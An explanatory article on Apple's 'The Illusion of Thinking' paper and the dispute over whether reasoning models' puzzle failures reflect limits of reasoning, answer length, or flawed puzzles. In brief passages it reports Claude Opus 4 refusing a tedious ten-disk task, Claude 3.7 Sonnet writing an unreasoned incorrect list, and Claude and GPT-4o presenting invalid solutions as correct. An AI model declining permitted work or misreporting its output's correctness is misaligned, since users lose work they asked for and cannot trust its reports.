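# Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute over its findings

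## What did Apple's researchers test, and what did they find?

Reasoning models are AI language models that write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer a question. Companies began releasing them in 2024, and they scored well above earlier models on tests of mathematics and programming. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), six Apple researchers tested several of these models on four classic puzzles, starting with small versions and adding pieces. The researchers reported that accuracy fell as the puzzles grew until, past some size, the models failed almost every time, which they called a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that size the models also began to write less intermediate text, although they had room for more.

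By then much of the AI industry was counting on longer thinking as its next source of progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (LLMs), took the Apple results as bad news for that hope. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he recalled that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pointed to longer thinking the previous November while conceding doubts about the older approach of training ever larger models. The press repeated the paper's strongest phrase, as in Live Science's *Cutting-edge AI models from OpenAI and DeepSeek undergo 'complete collapse'*. The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it warranted because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

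A year later, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the writer John Pavlus called the Apple critique credible but also described what reasoning models had done since. They had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. Reasoning models can plainly do hard intellectual work, but people still dispute what the puzzle failures measured.

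### Reasoning models and longer thinking

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. A standard model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes thinking tokens, in which it may try, check and abandon several approaches. Developers usually train models to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the kind of text that led to correct answers becomes more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its R1 model, which matched the performance of OpenAI's earlier o1.

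Longer thinking is one form of test-time scaling, which means raising a model's accuracy by letting it use more computation while it answers, without retraining it. Another form is to let the model try several times. Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten will usually fail it at k = 1 but probably pass it at k = 20.

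A reasoning model writes far more than a standard one, so a higher score might come from the extra text alone. One way to make the comparison fairer is to give both models the same total number of tokens. Because the standard model's answers are shorter, it can use its tokens to make more attempts.

### Why puzzles and not mathematics

Shojaee and colleagues first made this comparison in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the standard models did about as well as the reasoning models when both had the same budget. The reasoning models did slightly better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and their lead was wider on the 2025 edition.

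Two explanations fit that pattern. The newer contest might demand more reasoning, in which case the gap reflects a real advantage for the reasoning models. Or the training data might have included the older questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination, which would have raised the standard models' scores on the older tests. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so the newer exam was probably easier, yet the models scored lower on it. This suggested contamination, but the researchers could not settle the question with published exams.

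Puzzles gave the researchers more control. An experimenter can add a disk or a block without changing the rules. The prompt states all the rules, so a solver needs no outside knowledge, and a short program can check every move, including those a model tries in its thinking. But the puzzles only partly avoided contamination. Marcus noted that code for solving Tower of Hanoi is widely available online, and Apple's researchers themselves cited differences in training data to explain why models did much better on some puzzles than on others.

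### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a stack and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 disks must be on the spare peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the others move on top of it, which takes as many moves as getting them to the spare peg. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so one to five disks take 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

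The researchers asked for each move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Disk 1 is the smallest, and the pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2. Their prompt included a worked solution for three disks. The table below lists its seven moves and the position after each, with every stack written from bottom to top.

| Move | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3 2 1 | – | – |
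| `[1, 0, 2]` | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| `[2, 0, 1]` | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `[1, 2, 1]` | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| `[3, 0, 2]` | – | 2 1 | 3 |
| `[1, 1, 0]` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `[2, 1, 2]` | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| `[1, 0, 2]` | – | – | 3 2 1 |

The first three moves put the two smaller disks on the middle peg, the fourth moves the largest disk to the target peg, and the last three rebuild the stack on top of it. A model had to write out the complete list in this form. The researchers accepted any sequence of legal moves that ended in the right position, even if it wasn't the shortest.

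Checker Jumping uses a single row of squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours must change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it may not move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps, and 2N slides cover the remaining distance. That makes three moves with one checker of each colour and fifteen with three of each.

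In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, in the boat or on either bank, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Two pairs need five crossings and three pairs need eleven. Some of the larger instances turned out to have no solution.

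Blocks World starts with lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty space for a third. The solver must reach a target arrangement by moving only the top block of a stack, either onto another stack or into an empty space. With four blocks, B starts on top of A and D on top of C, and the target is a single stack of D, B, C, A from bottom to top. The targets always interleave the two original stacks, so the solver has to take both apart. The number of moves in the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, far more slowly than in Tower of Hanoi.

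### How the researchers ran the tests

The researchers mostly compared two pairs of models. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and they compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, the standard model it is built on. They chose these models because Anthropic and DeepSeek let users read the thinking text. OpenAI does not, so the researchers used its o3-mini, at medium and high effort, only to measure accuracy and token counts. They also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and they added another matched pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, for the conference version.

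The Claude and DeepSeek models had an output limit of 64,000 tokens per response. The researchers collected 25 responses for each puzzle at each size, leaving the models' usual randomness on so that the attempts differed, and kept those that followed the requested format. A simulator then played through each list of moves. For Tower of Hanoi, it checked that the peg existed and held a disk, that the named disk was on top, and that the disk would not land on a smaller one. An answer failed if it contained any illegal move or stopped short of the goal, so an eight-disk answer with 254 correct moves and one wrong one scored the same as an answer with no correct moves. The simulator also recorded the position of the first wrong move to show how far each answer had got.

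### Easy, middling and hard puzzles

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models, sometimes better, and used fewer tokens. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models did better, by a growing margin. Both kinds of model scored zero on the largest puzzles, though the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at larger sizes than the standard models' did.

Tower of Hanoi shows most clearly how abruptly accuracy fell. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. Marcus, reading from the paper's chart, put its accuracy below 80 percent at seven disks and near zero at eight, and o3-mini at its high setting did no better. DeepSeek-R1 was still 18.2 percent accurate at eight disks but collapsed at nine. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 127 at seven disks to 255 at eight, so the drop looks steeper on a chart that counts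 disks than it would on one that counts moves.

The size at which models failed varied widely from puzzle to puzzle. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was down to 44.1 percent at only four blocks, though the researchers place its full collapse at 30. Claude with thinking could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes eleven crossings, and its first wrong move typically came at about the fourth. In ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, the same model often made around 100 correct moves before its first error. Solution length therefore does not predict which puzzle a model will find hard. The researchers suggested that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are scarce on the web, but this is a guess, since nobody outside Anthropic can search Claude's training data. In the revised version, they wrote that their measure of size is mostly useful for comparing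 a model's behaviour within one puzzle.

The pass@k comparison came out the same way. Shojaee and colleagues gave each pair equal token budgets and averaged the results over the puzzles at low, medium and high difficulty. Standard models led on the easy puzzles. On the medium ones, unlike on MATH-500, additional attempts did not let them catch up with the reasoning models. This is decent evidence that training a model to reason adds something beyond using more tokens, at least at that level of difficulty. On the hard puzzles, neither kind of model succeeded at any budget the researchers tried. Because the figures are averages over four quite different puzzles, readers cannot tell from them which puzzle contributed most to the gap.

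### The fall in thinking tokens

The researchers gave more weight to how much the models wrote while reasoning than to their failure on large puzzles, which was perhaps unsurprising. They measured "reasoning effort" by the number of thinking tokens. This number rose at first with the size of the puzzle, as one would expect when there are more moves to work out, but began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed. The decline was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most cases the models were well short of their output limit when the decline began.

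Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on test-time scaling. If a model benefits from longer thinking, it should think longer on harder problems, but these models thought less just where they were starting to fail. In the June version, the researchers described the pattern as consistent across all three of the main reasoning models. In the revised version, they made the slightly weaker claim that it was common across most experiments. Token counts also show only how much a model wrote, not why it stopped.

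### Inside Claude's thinking

The prompts told the models to write out a complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their thinking. The researchers wrote a program to extract these lists. It searched for lists that followed "moves =" and for other lists in brackets, removed comments, put the moves into a standard form and recorded how far through the thinking each list appeared. If a list was repeated, the program kept only the first copy. The researchers then ran each remaining list through the simulator. They did this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, so the findings may not hold for DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini.

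For Tower of Hanoi, the revised version divides the results by number of disks. With one to four disks, Claude tended to find a correct solution early and then carry on to write incorrect ones, so candidates from late in the thinking were less accurate than those from the start. Researchers call this overthinking. With five to seven disks the order reversed. Early candidates were mostly wrong and accuracy improved somewhat as the thinking went on. From eight disks upwards almost no candidate was correct at any point. (In the June version the authors had put the first boundary one disk lower, between three and four.)

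The middle group gives the best evidence in these data that the thinking helps, because there the extra text brings Claude closer to a right answer. The overthinking result needs more care, because the researchers counted repeated lists of moves only once. The revised version prints part of Claude's thinking on a two-disk puzzle. Claude finds the correct three moves almost at once, then goes over the same solution six more times, partly because the description of the goal in its prompt looked garbled. This counts as one correct candidate near the start and nothing afterwards. Any new list later on would more likely be wrong, since the correct one had already been counted. Some of the decline in accuracy on easy puzzles may therefore come from the way the researchers counted, though Claude wasted tokens either way.

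In a second printed example, from River Crossing with two pairs, Claude checked its own work badly. Three times it rejected a legal position as a violation. It then accepted a crossing that left one actor on the far bank with a rival's agent, announced that the solution was correct and submitted it. These are only two examples, and the authors chose them. There is also an older doubt about whether thinking text records what a model does. Marcus cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who found that the two do not always correspond. Readers can therefore only guess at the computation that led Claude to write a wrong list.

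### What the authors concluded

The researchers concluded that reasoning models, despite appearing to check their own work, do not develop problem-solving skills that carry over to larger versions of the same task. They wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Iman Mirzadeh, who shared the lead authorship, was blunter in a message to Marcus. He pointed to an experiment in which even giving the models the algorithm did not help, and judged from the models' thinking that "their process is not logical and intelligent". He also wrote that the argument was never that models have limits and humans do not.

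"The Illusion of Thinking" lists limitations that are narrower than the debate that followed. The four puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning and may not represent everyday problems or problems that depend on knowledge. The researchers used most of the models through the companies' interfaces and could not examine their internal workings. Their method also requires a simulator that can check every step, and no such simulator exists for less structured subjects.

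## Did the models fail at Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long?

Apple's researchers asked the models to write out every move, and in Tower of Hanoi the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. Within days, critics argued that the models had run out of space for their answers, or had predicted that they would, and that the collapse in accuracy therefore showed little about reasoning. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared version of this objection.

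### A joke that people took seriously

Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, an American funding organisation. He had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus write much of the comment and listed it as first author under the name "C. Opus", with Anthropic as its affiliation. In *Anthropic fires back*, RCR Wireless mistook the comment for a reply from the company and later had to correct the article. Lawsen soon explained that the comment was a joke filled with errors, The Decoder reported. Kellogg's *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire" and saying a researcher had told him that real conference submissions were often about as good.

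The explanation that the comment was a joke spread more slowly than the comment itself. As late as November 2025, Shin (2025) presented it to a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, and corrected the write-up six days after publishing it. Marcus dismissed the comment as "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

The rebuttal's arguments need to be judged separately from its origin. Its complaint that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution was correct, and Apple's researchers changed their paper because of it. Other critics argued in earnest that the answers were too long, so that claim needs checking too.

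### How many tokens a solution takes

A move such as `[1, 0, 2]` takes about ten tokens, counting brackets, digits, commas and spaces. The middle column below uses that figure and assumes the model writes the list of moves once. The last column follows the first version of the comment, which assumed five tokens a move but also that the model writes the whole list again at every step.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list rewritten at every step |
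|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 19,845 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335 million |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is enough to write out the complete answer once for up to twelve disks. Their accuracy collapsed at eight or nine disks, where the answer takes up less than a tenth of that limit.

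Opus and Lawsen first reached a much lower limit because their formula, 5 × (2^N − 1)^2, squares the number of moves. It allows six disks for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, and seven for o3-mini, which had 100,000 tokens. But the first version of their paper gave these limits as 7–8 and 8, close to where the models had failed. Squaring the number of moves was wrong in any case, since Apple's prompt asks for only one list of moves in the final answer. Claude also solved most of the seven-disk puzzles, although by this formula each answer would have needed about 81,000 tokens, more than its limit.

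In a corrected version, Opus and Lawsen assumed about ten tokens a move, which raised the limit to 12 or 13 disks. In an appendix, they restated the result of the old calculation as 6 or 7. They conceded that accuracy had collapsed with fewer disks than the new limit would predict. They explained this with another argument from the first version, that models sometimes choose to stop.

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, made a more careful calculation but misread the result. They assumed eight tokens a move and calculated that failure becomes inevitable at around 13 disks. They wrote that this corresponds to the failure points Apple reported, but it is four or five disks too high. They also noted that thinking draws on the same allowance, and estimated that it uses 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately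 complex puzzles. Even 20,000 tokens of thinking plus an eight-disk answer comes to less than 23,000.

The length of the thinking does matter on larger puzzles, because the prompt asked for complete lists in the thinking as well as in the answer. A model that wrote out the full twelve-disk solution in both places would need about 82,000 tokens, so even twelve disks may be too many for a model that follows the instructions. With eight disks, the same model could write the 255-move list 25 times before running out of tokens. Marcus similarly granted in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the largest answers were too long for some models and that Apple's researchers should have dealt with the point, but he noted that 255 moves fit easily.

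A later experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on and off, and two DeepSeek models for complete solutions to puzzles with up to eight disks. They allowed only 30,000 tokens, less than half of Apple's limit. No response reached that limit, yet every model's accuracy still collapsed.

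### Running out of room or giving up

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple replied to critics in the revised version of their paper. Their main evidence on length is where the first wrong move occurs. If a model runs out of tokens, its list of moves should be correct up to the point where it stops, but they found mistakes much earlier. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the paper gives both figures), and with ten disks at around move 100 of 1,023. They also removed puzzles with more than twelve disks, so the objection in its simplest form no longer applied.

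Early mistakes are good evidence that the models did not hit the length limit while writing, but weaker evidence against the claim that they chose not to do the work. Opus and Lawsen quoted an answer from someone else's rerun, posted on Twitter, in which the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Such an answer would fail under Apple's all-or-nothing scoring even if every move in it were legal. But stopping early doesn't explain lists that contain illegal moves.

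Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, found behaviour that fits those lists better. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he described rerunning the Tower of Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more disks, Claude said the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list in the requested format without reasoning about it. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the list. When Chan asked it for ten disks in Anthropic's chatbot app, it called the task "extremely tedious and error prone".

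A model that writes out a list hastily like this would probably make a mistake early, even if it could have gone further with more care. Such haste could also explain an odd result in Apple's tests. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as inconsistency in how models apply a learned strategy, but a model that writes longer lists less carefully would produce the same pattern.

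But Chan saw Claude give up only at nine disks or more, and Apple had already found its accuracy close to zero at eight, so on this evidence giving up does not explain the first failures. He also gave no figures for how often Claude gave up. Giving up may still explain much of what the models did on the largest puzzles, including some of the fall in thinking tokens. Counting unfinished lists and lists with illegal moves at each puzzle size would help to distinguish giving up from making mistakes.

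### Asking for a few moves at a time

If the models failed because the answers were too long, they should do better when asked for shorter ones. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, then started the next request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model succeeded less often as the puzzles grew, and it failed consistently from about eight disks, close to where the models Apple tested had collapsed.

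No single request in this experiment came near an output limit, and none asked for a long list of moves that the model might avoid writing. The experiment is therefore the best evidence here that length alone did not cause the collapse. It was still a small test of a different model, and the researchers had to estimate Apple's accuracy figures from published charts to compare the two. Working in stages also leaves some of the difficulty of a long solution. One mistake at any stage ruins the attempt, so even a small error rate matters more as the number of moves grows. The model also has to work out from the position of the disks how much of the plan it has completed, which it doesn't need to do when it writes the whole solution at once.

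The researchers also tried two copies of the model in dialogue. Each received the other's latest moves, worked out the resulting position and proposed the next few. This pair began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials the models made no illegal moves but repeatedly made progress and then undid it. The dialogue used many tokens even when it made no headway, whereas the single model used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard for it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggested that the pair carried on because the models estimated the puzzle to be solvable. Token counts are weak evidence for that, because a conversation stuck in a loop would use many tokens anyway.

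In October 2025 Su and colleagues extended the step-by-step approach. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle with two commands, one to move the top disk from one peg to another and one to end the game. The simulator blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each move. The models could also see the full history of their moves. They therefore did not have to remember where the disks were, and an illegal move could not spoil the attempt.

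The models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Their accuracy collapsed with fewer disks, and they fell into loops, returning to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, they often repeated the same continuation when they came back to a position, although the history showed that it had led nowhere. The researchers then compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. As the puzzles grew, the choices became less like either player's. The models were following habits that stopped leading to the goal on larger puzzles.

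Su and colleagues proposed that a complete solution may be easier because a model can reproduce one from its training data, whereas it has to work out each single move afresh. That would fit the results, but they ran each test only once. More importantly, both models in the interactive test were standard models, which did no long thinking before each move. The researchers suggested that reasoning models might behave similarly, but did not test this.

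Other researchers got far better results from small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. It asked for one step per call and used voting to catch errors. *LEAD* (2026) tested a related method, in which the prompt contains the best strategy and each call shows the model only the current position. The model then writes one move and the resulting position. Su and colleagues instead kept the whole history in view and supplied no method for choosing moves. Either difference might explain the loops.

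MAKER's success depended on the whole system, including the program that divided up the work and counted the votes. But it makes it unlikely that Apple's results came from a general inability to follow the rules of Tower of Hanoi. Language models can choose individual moves reliably enough for another program to assemble them into a very long solution. At eight disks, the models Apple tested could not keep a few hundred such moves correct in one response.

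### Asking for a program

Opus and Lawsen proposed a different way round the length of the answer. They asked models to solve the puzzle with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. The full list would have 32,767 moves and take about 330,000 tokens. They reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens and concluded that the models' reasoning was intact. A function that does the job can be as short as this:

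```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
```

The function moves the smaller disks off the largest one, and later back on top of it, by calling itself with one fewer disk until none are left. Running `hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)` prints every move.

The test is weak evidence about Apple's experiment. Opus and Lawsen gave no accuracy figures and admitted in a footnote that they had run too few trials for a solid result. They wrote that they had tested "the same models", but Apple had tested only one of the four they named, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other three were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

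The test's design is also a problem because it removes the effect of puzzle size, which Apple's researchers wanted to study. The same function solves three disks or fifteen, so asking for the fifteen-disk version is no harder. A model could also reproduce such a well-known function from memory. The test does show that the models could produce the general method in a form a computer could run, which is more than a memorised list of moves for one size.

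Apple's researchers wrote that standard solutions to their puzzles probably appear in the models' training data. And as Mirzadeh had told Marcus, putting the method in the prompt did not help. Both sides can therefore agree that the models knew a correct procedure but failed to carry it out move by move. They disagree about whether having to do so is a fair test of reasoning.

### Whether to test a model without tools

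In ordinary use a model often has tools, such as a program that runs the code it writes, and Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model without them. He doubted that he could write out 1,023 moves himself without a mistake, and said he would write a script instead. He considered it part of intelligence to notice that a program would do the job better. Khan and colleagues similarly argued that Apple's set-up turned a problem solver into a "human simulator" that has to copy out thousands of steps. They used the term "agentic gap" for the difference between what a model can work out and what it can do without tools.

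Marcus agreed that models can sometimes solve the puzzles with code, and counted this in favour of his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. But he thought that using code missed the purpose of the test. A teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration, which an answer produced by software doesn't show. Shojaee and colleagues used the same analogy in their reply, and added that a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could hardly be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

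The exam analogy is a fair defence of testing without tools, but it is less convincing for this test. A teacher checking for understanding would not usually ask for 255 lines of routine working and fail a student for one slip, and would give most of the marks for stating the method and explaining why it works. But reciting a program would not prove understanding either. Marcus's stronger point is that retrieved code helps less with problems that are new or that change along the way. A version of the puzzle with altered rules and no ready-made program would test this better than asking for a list of moves or a program for the standard puzzle.

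The argument about complex code is a prediction that was already doubtful in June 2025. Chan observed that models could often complete software tasks that take people an hour, while the same generation of models failed at eight disks. People can also write programs for calculations they could never do correctly on paper. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* accepts that code solves Tower of Hanoi easily, but gives a more modest reason for using the puzzle: it measures how many dependent steps an AI system can complete. Long tasks without a ready-made program may require that ability, whether or not it counts as reasoning.

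A model with tools also has to do much of the reasoning itself. Khan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models access to Python and a solvable River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o, a standard model, wrote a program based on a faulty plan and presented the invalid result as its solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it used Python to check the plan, found the error and switched to a method that worked. This was a case study rather than a set of repeated trials, and it did not include Tower of Hanoi.

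## Which puzzles were impossible or badly worded, and what remains without them?

Some of the River Crossing puzzles in the June version of Apple's paper had no solution, and the models lost marks for not solving them. Critics also objected to the wording of some prompts. These faults are unrelated to the length of the answers, and they affect some puzzles far more than others.

### When everyone can get across

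In River Crossing, an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. When both banks have agents, every actor must therefore be on the same bank as their own agent.

Suppose there are five actor-agent pairs and the boat holds three people. Actors cross first, with one bringing the boat back each time, until three of them are on the far bank. Their three agents then join them. Unless those three agents simply go back, a complete pair has to return with the boat. That leaves three pairs on the near bank. The three agents there cross together, and the remaining actors follow in small groups. The plan takes eleven crossings.

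With six pairs, the plan fails after the pair returns, because four agents are then on the near bank and only three fit in the boat. An agent who stayed behind would be with actors whose own agents had left. The group can only send one pair over and bring one pair back, which makes no progress. By the same reasoning, a two-person boat is enough for at most three pairs. Efimova (2018) proves both limits in *River Crossing Problems* and notes that the mathematician Luca Pacioli already knew in the early sixteenth century that four or five couples need a three-person boat.

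A boat for four removes the limit because it holds two complete pairs. One pair can stay in the boat throughout and take the other pairs across one at a time. With N pairs, this takes N − 1 crossings over and N − 2 back, or 2N − 3 in all, which is 197 for a hundred pairs. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) give the same formula in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*.

### Apple's impossible cases

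Apple's researchers never used a boat that held more than three people, so every puzzle in the June version with six or more pairs was impossible. The models scored zero on all of them. Opus and Lawsen wrote that the models had received these zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gave no example of a model doing so. The scoring would have hidden any such case, because a reply that the crossing was impossible would contain no list of moves, and the researchers would have either marked it wrong or discarded it for ignoring the requested format.

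In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues stop at five pairs. They explain that the "puzzle dynamics shift" beyond that point, but do not say that the larger puzzles are unsolvable. In their defence, they argue that the collapse came earlier, since the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution takes only eleven crossings.

A model's failure at three pairs still stands after the impossible puzzles are dropped, but very little of the River Crossing experiment remains. Only four sizes are left, and the boat gets bigger between three pairs and four. The system prompt, the standing instructions given before each puzzle, also included a full solution for two pairs to show the format, so a model could pass the smallest size by copying. The remaining results can show that a model fails at some short puzzles, but not that accuracy collapses as a single puzzle grows.

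Apple's other puzzles still provide evidence for that, because Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and its version of Blocks World have solutions at every size. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, including River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy versions and often fell by more than 50 percent past some level of difficulty. They define this threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, but any falling curve has such a point, so the size of the drops is better evidence than the existence of a threshold.

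### What Gemini could solve

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on River Crossing, using only puzzles that can be solved. They made small changes to Apple's prompts and ran each combination of pair count and boat size ten times. The table shows three of their results, along with the number of crossings and Spahn and Zeilberger's count of how many shortest solutions each puzzle has. The count treats all actors as interchangeable with one another, and all agents likewise.

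| Pairs | Boat holds | Crossings | Shortest solutions | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | little trouble |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 25 | among its worst results |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | 361 | solved reliably |

Gemini's success at three pairs shows that not all reasoning models share the failure Apple's researchers rely on. The retest didn't include Claude, DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini, so it doesn't show that the researchers were wrong about those models.

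Apple's explanation that puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web is also doubtful because the classic form of the puzzle has three couples and a boat that holds two. Efimova traces it to a collection from about the year 800, and AI researchers have used it and its close relative, the missionaries and cannibals problem, as textbook examples since the early 1960s. Claude's training data very probably contained the solution, though with husbands and wives instead of actors and agents. Either Claude did not connect the two versions or it could not apply the solution to Apple's version.

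Gemini did worst at four and five pairs with a boat for three, where it also used the most tokens. So some solvable River Crossing puzzles are hard for a strong reasoning model, which supports Apple's broader claim. But the difficulty does not rise steadily with size. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues blamed the small number of solutions at five pairs. The counts in the table don't fit that explanation, since the three-pair puzzle has fewer shortest solutions and Gemini did well on it. (They also wrote that the larger puzzles with a boat for three have more solutions, but by their own criterion those puzzles have none.) Familiarity is a better guess, because a model can recall the answer to the classic three-pair puzzle but probably has to work out the five-pair one.

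The hundred-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. In the solution, everybody always travels with their own agent, so no crossing can break the rules, and the same two steps repeat until the near bank is empty. The model still has to find this method, which GPT-4o failed to do for 20 pairs in Khan and colleagues' case study. After that, it has a long list to write and almost nothing to work out. The result is good evidence for Opus and Lawsen's more general point that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

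Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, offer another reason why models struggle with the smaller boats. In Blocks World, a solver can tell whether a block is free to move by looking at the top of its stack. In River Crossing, it has to check everyone on both banks after each crossing, and with five pairs and a boat for three there can be 175 possible boatloads. The researchers trained two small language models on solved puzzles with up to seven pieces or pairs. The better one then solved 81 percent of larger Blocks World puzzles, but neither solved any River Crossing puzzles, even small ones. These models had at most 124 million parameters and generated no reasoning before their answers, so their failures provide little direct evidence about Claude or Gemini. The explanation fits the hundred-pair result, because keeping every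 pair together makes the checking unnecessary.

### Asking for the fewest moves

In the June version, the researchers asked the models for the "minimum sequence of moves" in Blocks World and Checker Jumping. Their program accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, but the models were not told this. Opus and Lawsen objected that a model following the Blocks World prompt would attempt a harder task than the one Apple scored.

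Finding the shortest Blocks World solution is generally much harder than finding any solution. With enough table space, a solver can take every stack apart and rebuild the target from the bottom, moving each block at most twice. To save moves, it has to decide which blocks can go straight to their final places and which it must first set aside. Each choice affects the others, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Opus and Lawsen cite John Slaney and Sylvie Thiébaux, who showed that a solver can find a nearly shortest solution in time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding the very shortest is NP-hard, which means a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for many other difficult problems.

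Apple's Blocks World puzzles are a special case, however, because the start and the target follow the same pattern at every size. With an even number of blocks, a solver can move the first stack to the empty space in its original order by temporarily placing its blocks on the second stack. It can then build the target by taking blocks alternately from the two stacks. This takes 2N − 1 moves for N blocks. With four blocks, that is seven moves, the fewest possible.

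DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than half of the four-block puzzles, and the instruction to find the shortest solution is unlikely to be the main reason. A longer solution would still have passed, so the instruction could have caused a failure only if the model searched until it ran out of tokens, or replaced a valid answer with a shorter one that broke the rules. The instruction makes no difference in Checker Jumping, because checkers cannot move backward and so every complete solution has the same number of moves.

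Shojaee and colleagues dropped "minimum" from both prompts in the revised version, although their main text still gives the fewest moves as the aim of Blocks World. The new wording strengthens their results only if they reran the models with it. The old wording matters more for their findings about how long models think, because it makes sense for a model asked for the shortest solution to keep working after it finds a valid one.

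### Two examples of Claude's thinking

Something similar happens in Apple's printed example of overthinking, where Claude repeats its correct solution to a two-disk Tower of Hanoi six times. In the second repetition, it writes that the description of the goal omits the larger disk's number, which may be a typo. It then infers the intended goal and confirms its answer, but raises the same problem in the fourth repetition. In the fifth, it writes that it is second-guessing itself because the problem asked for the "minimum sequence of moves".

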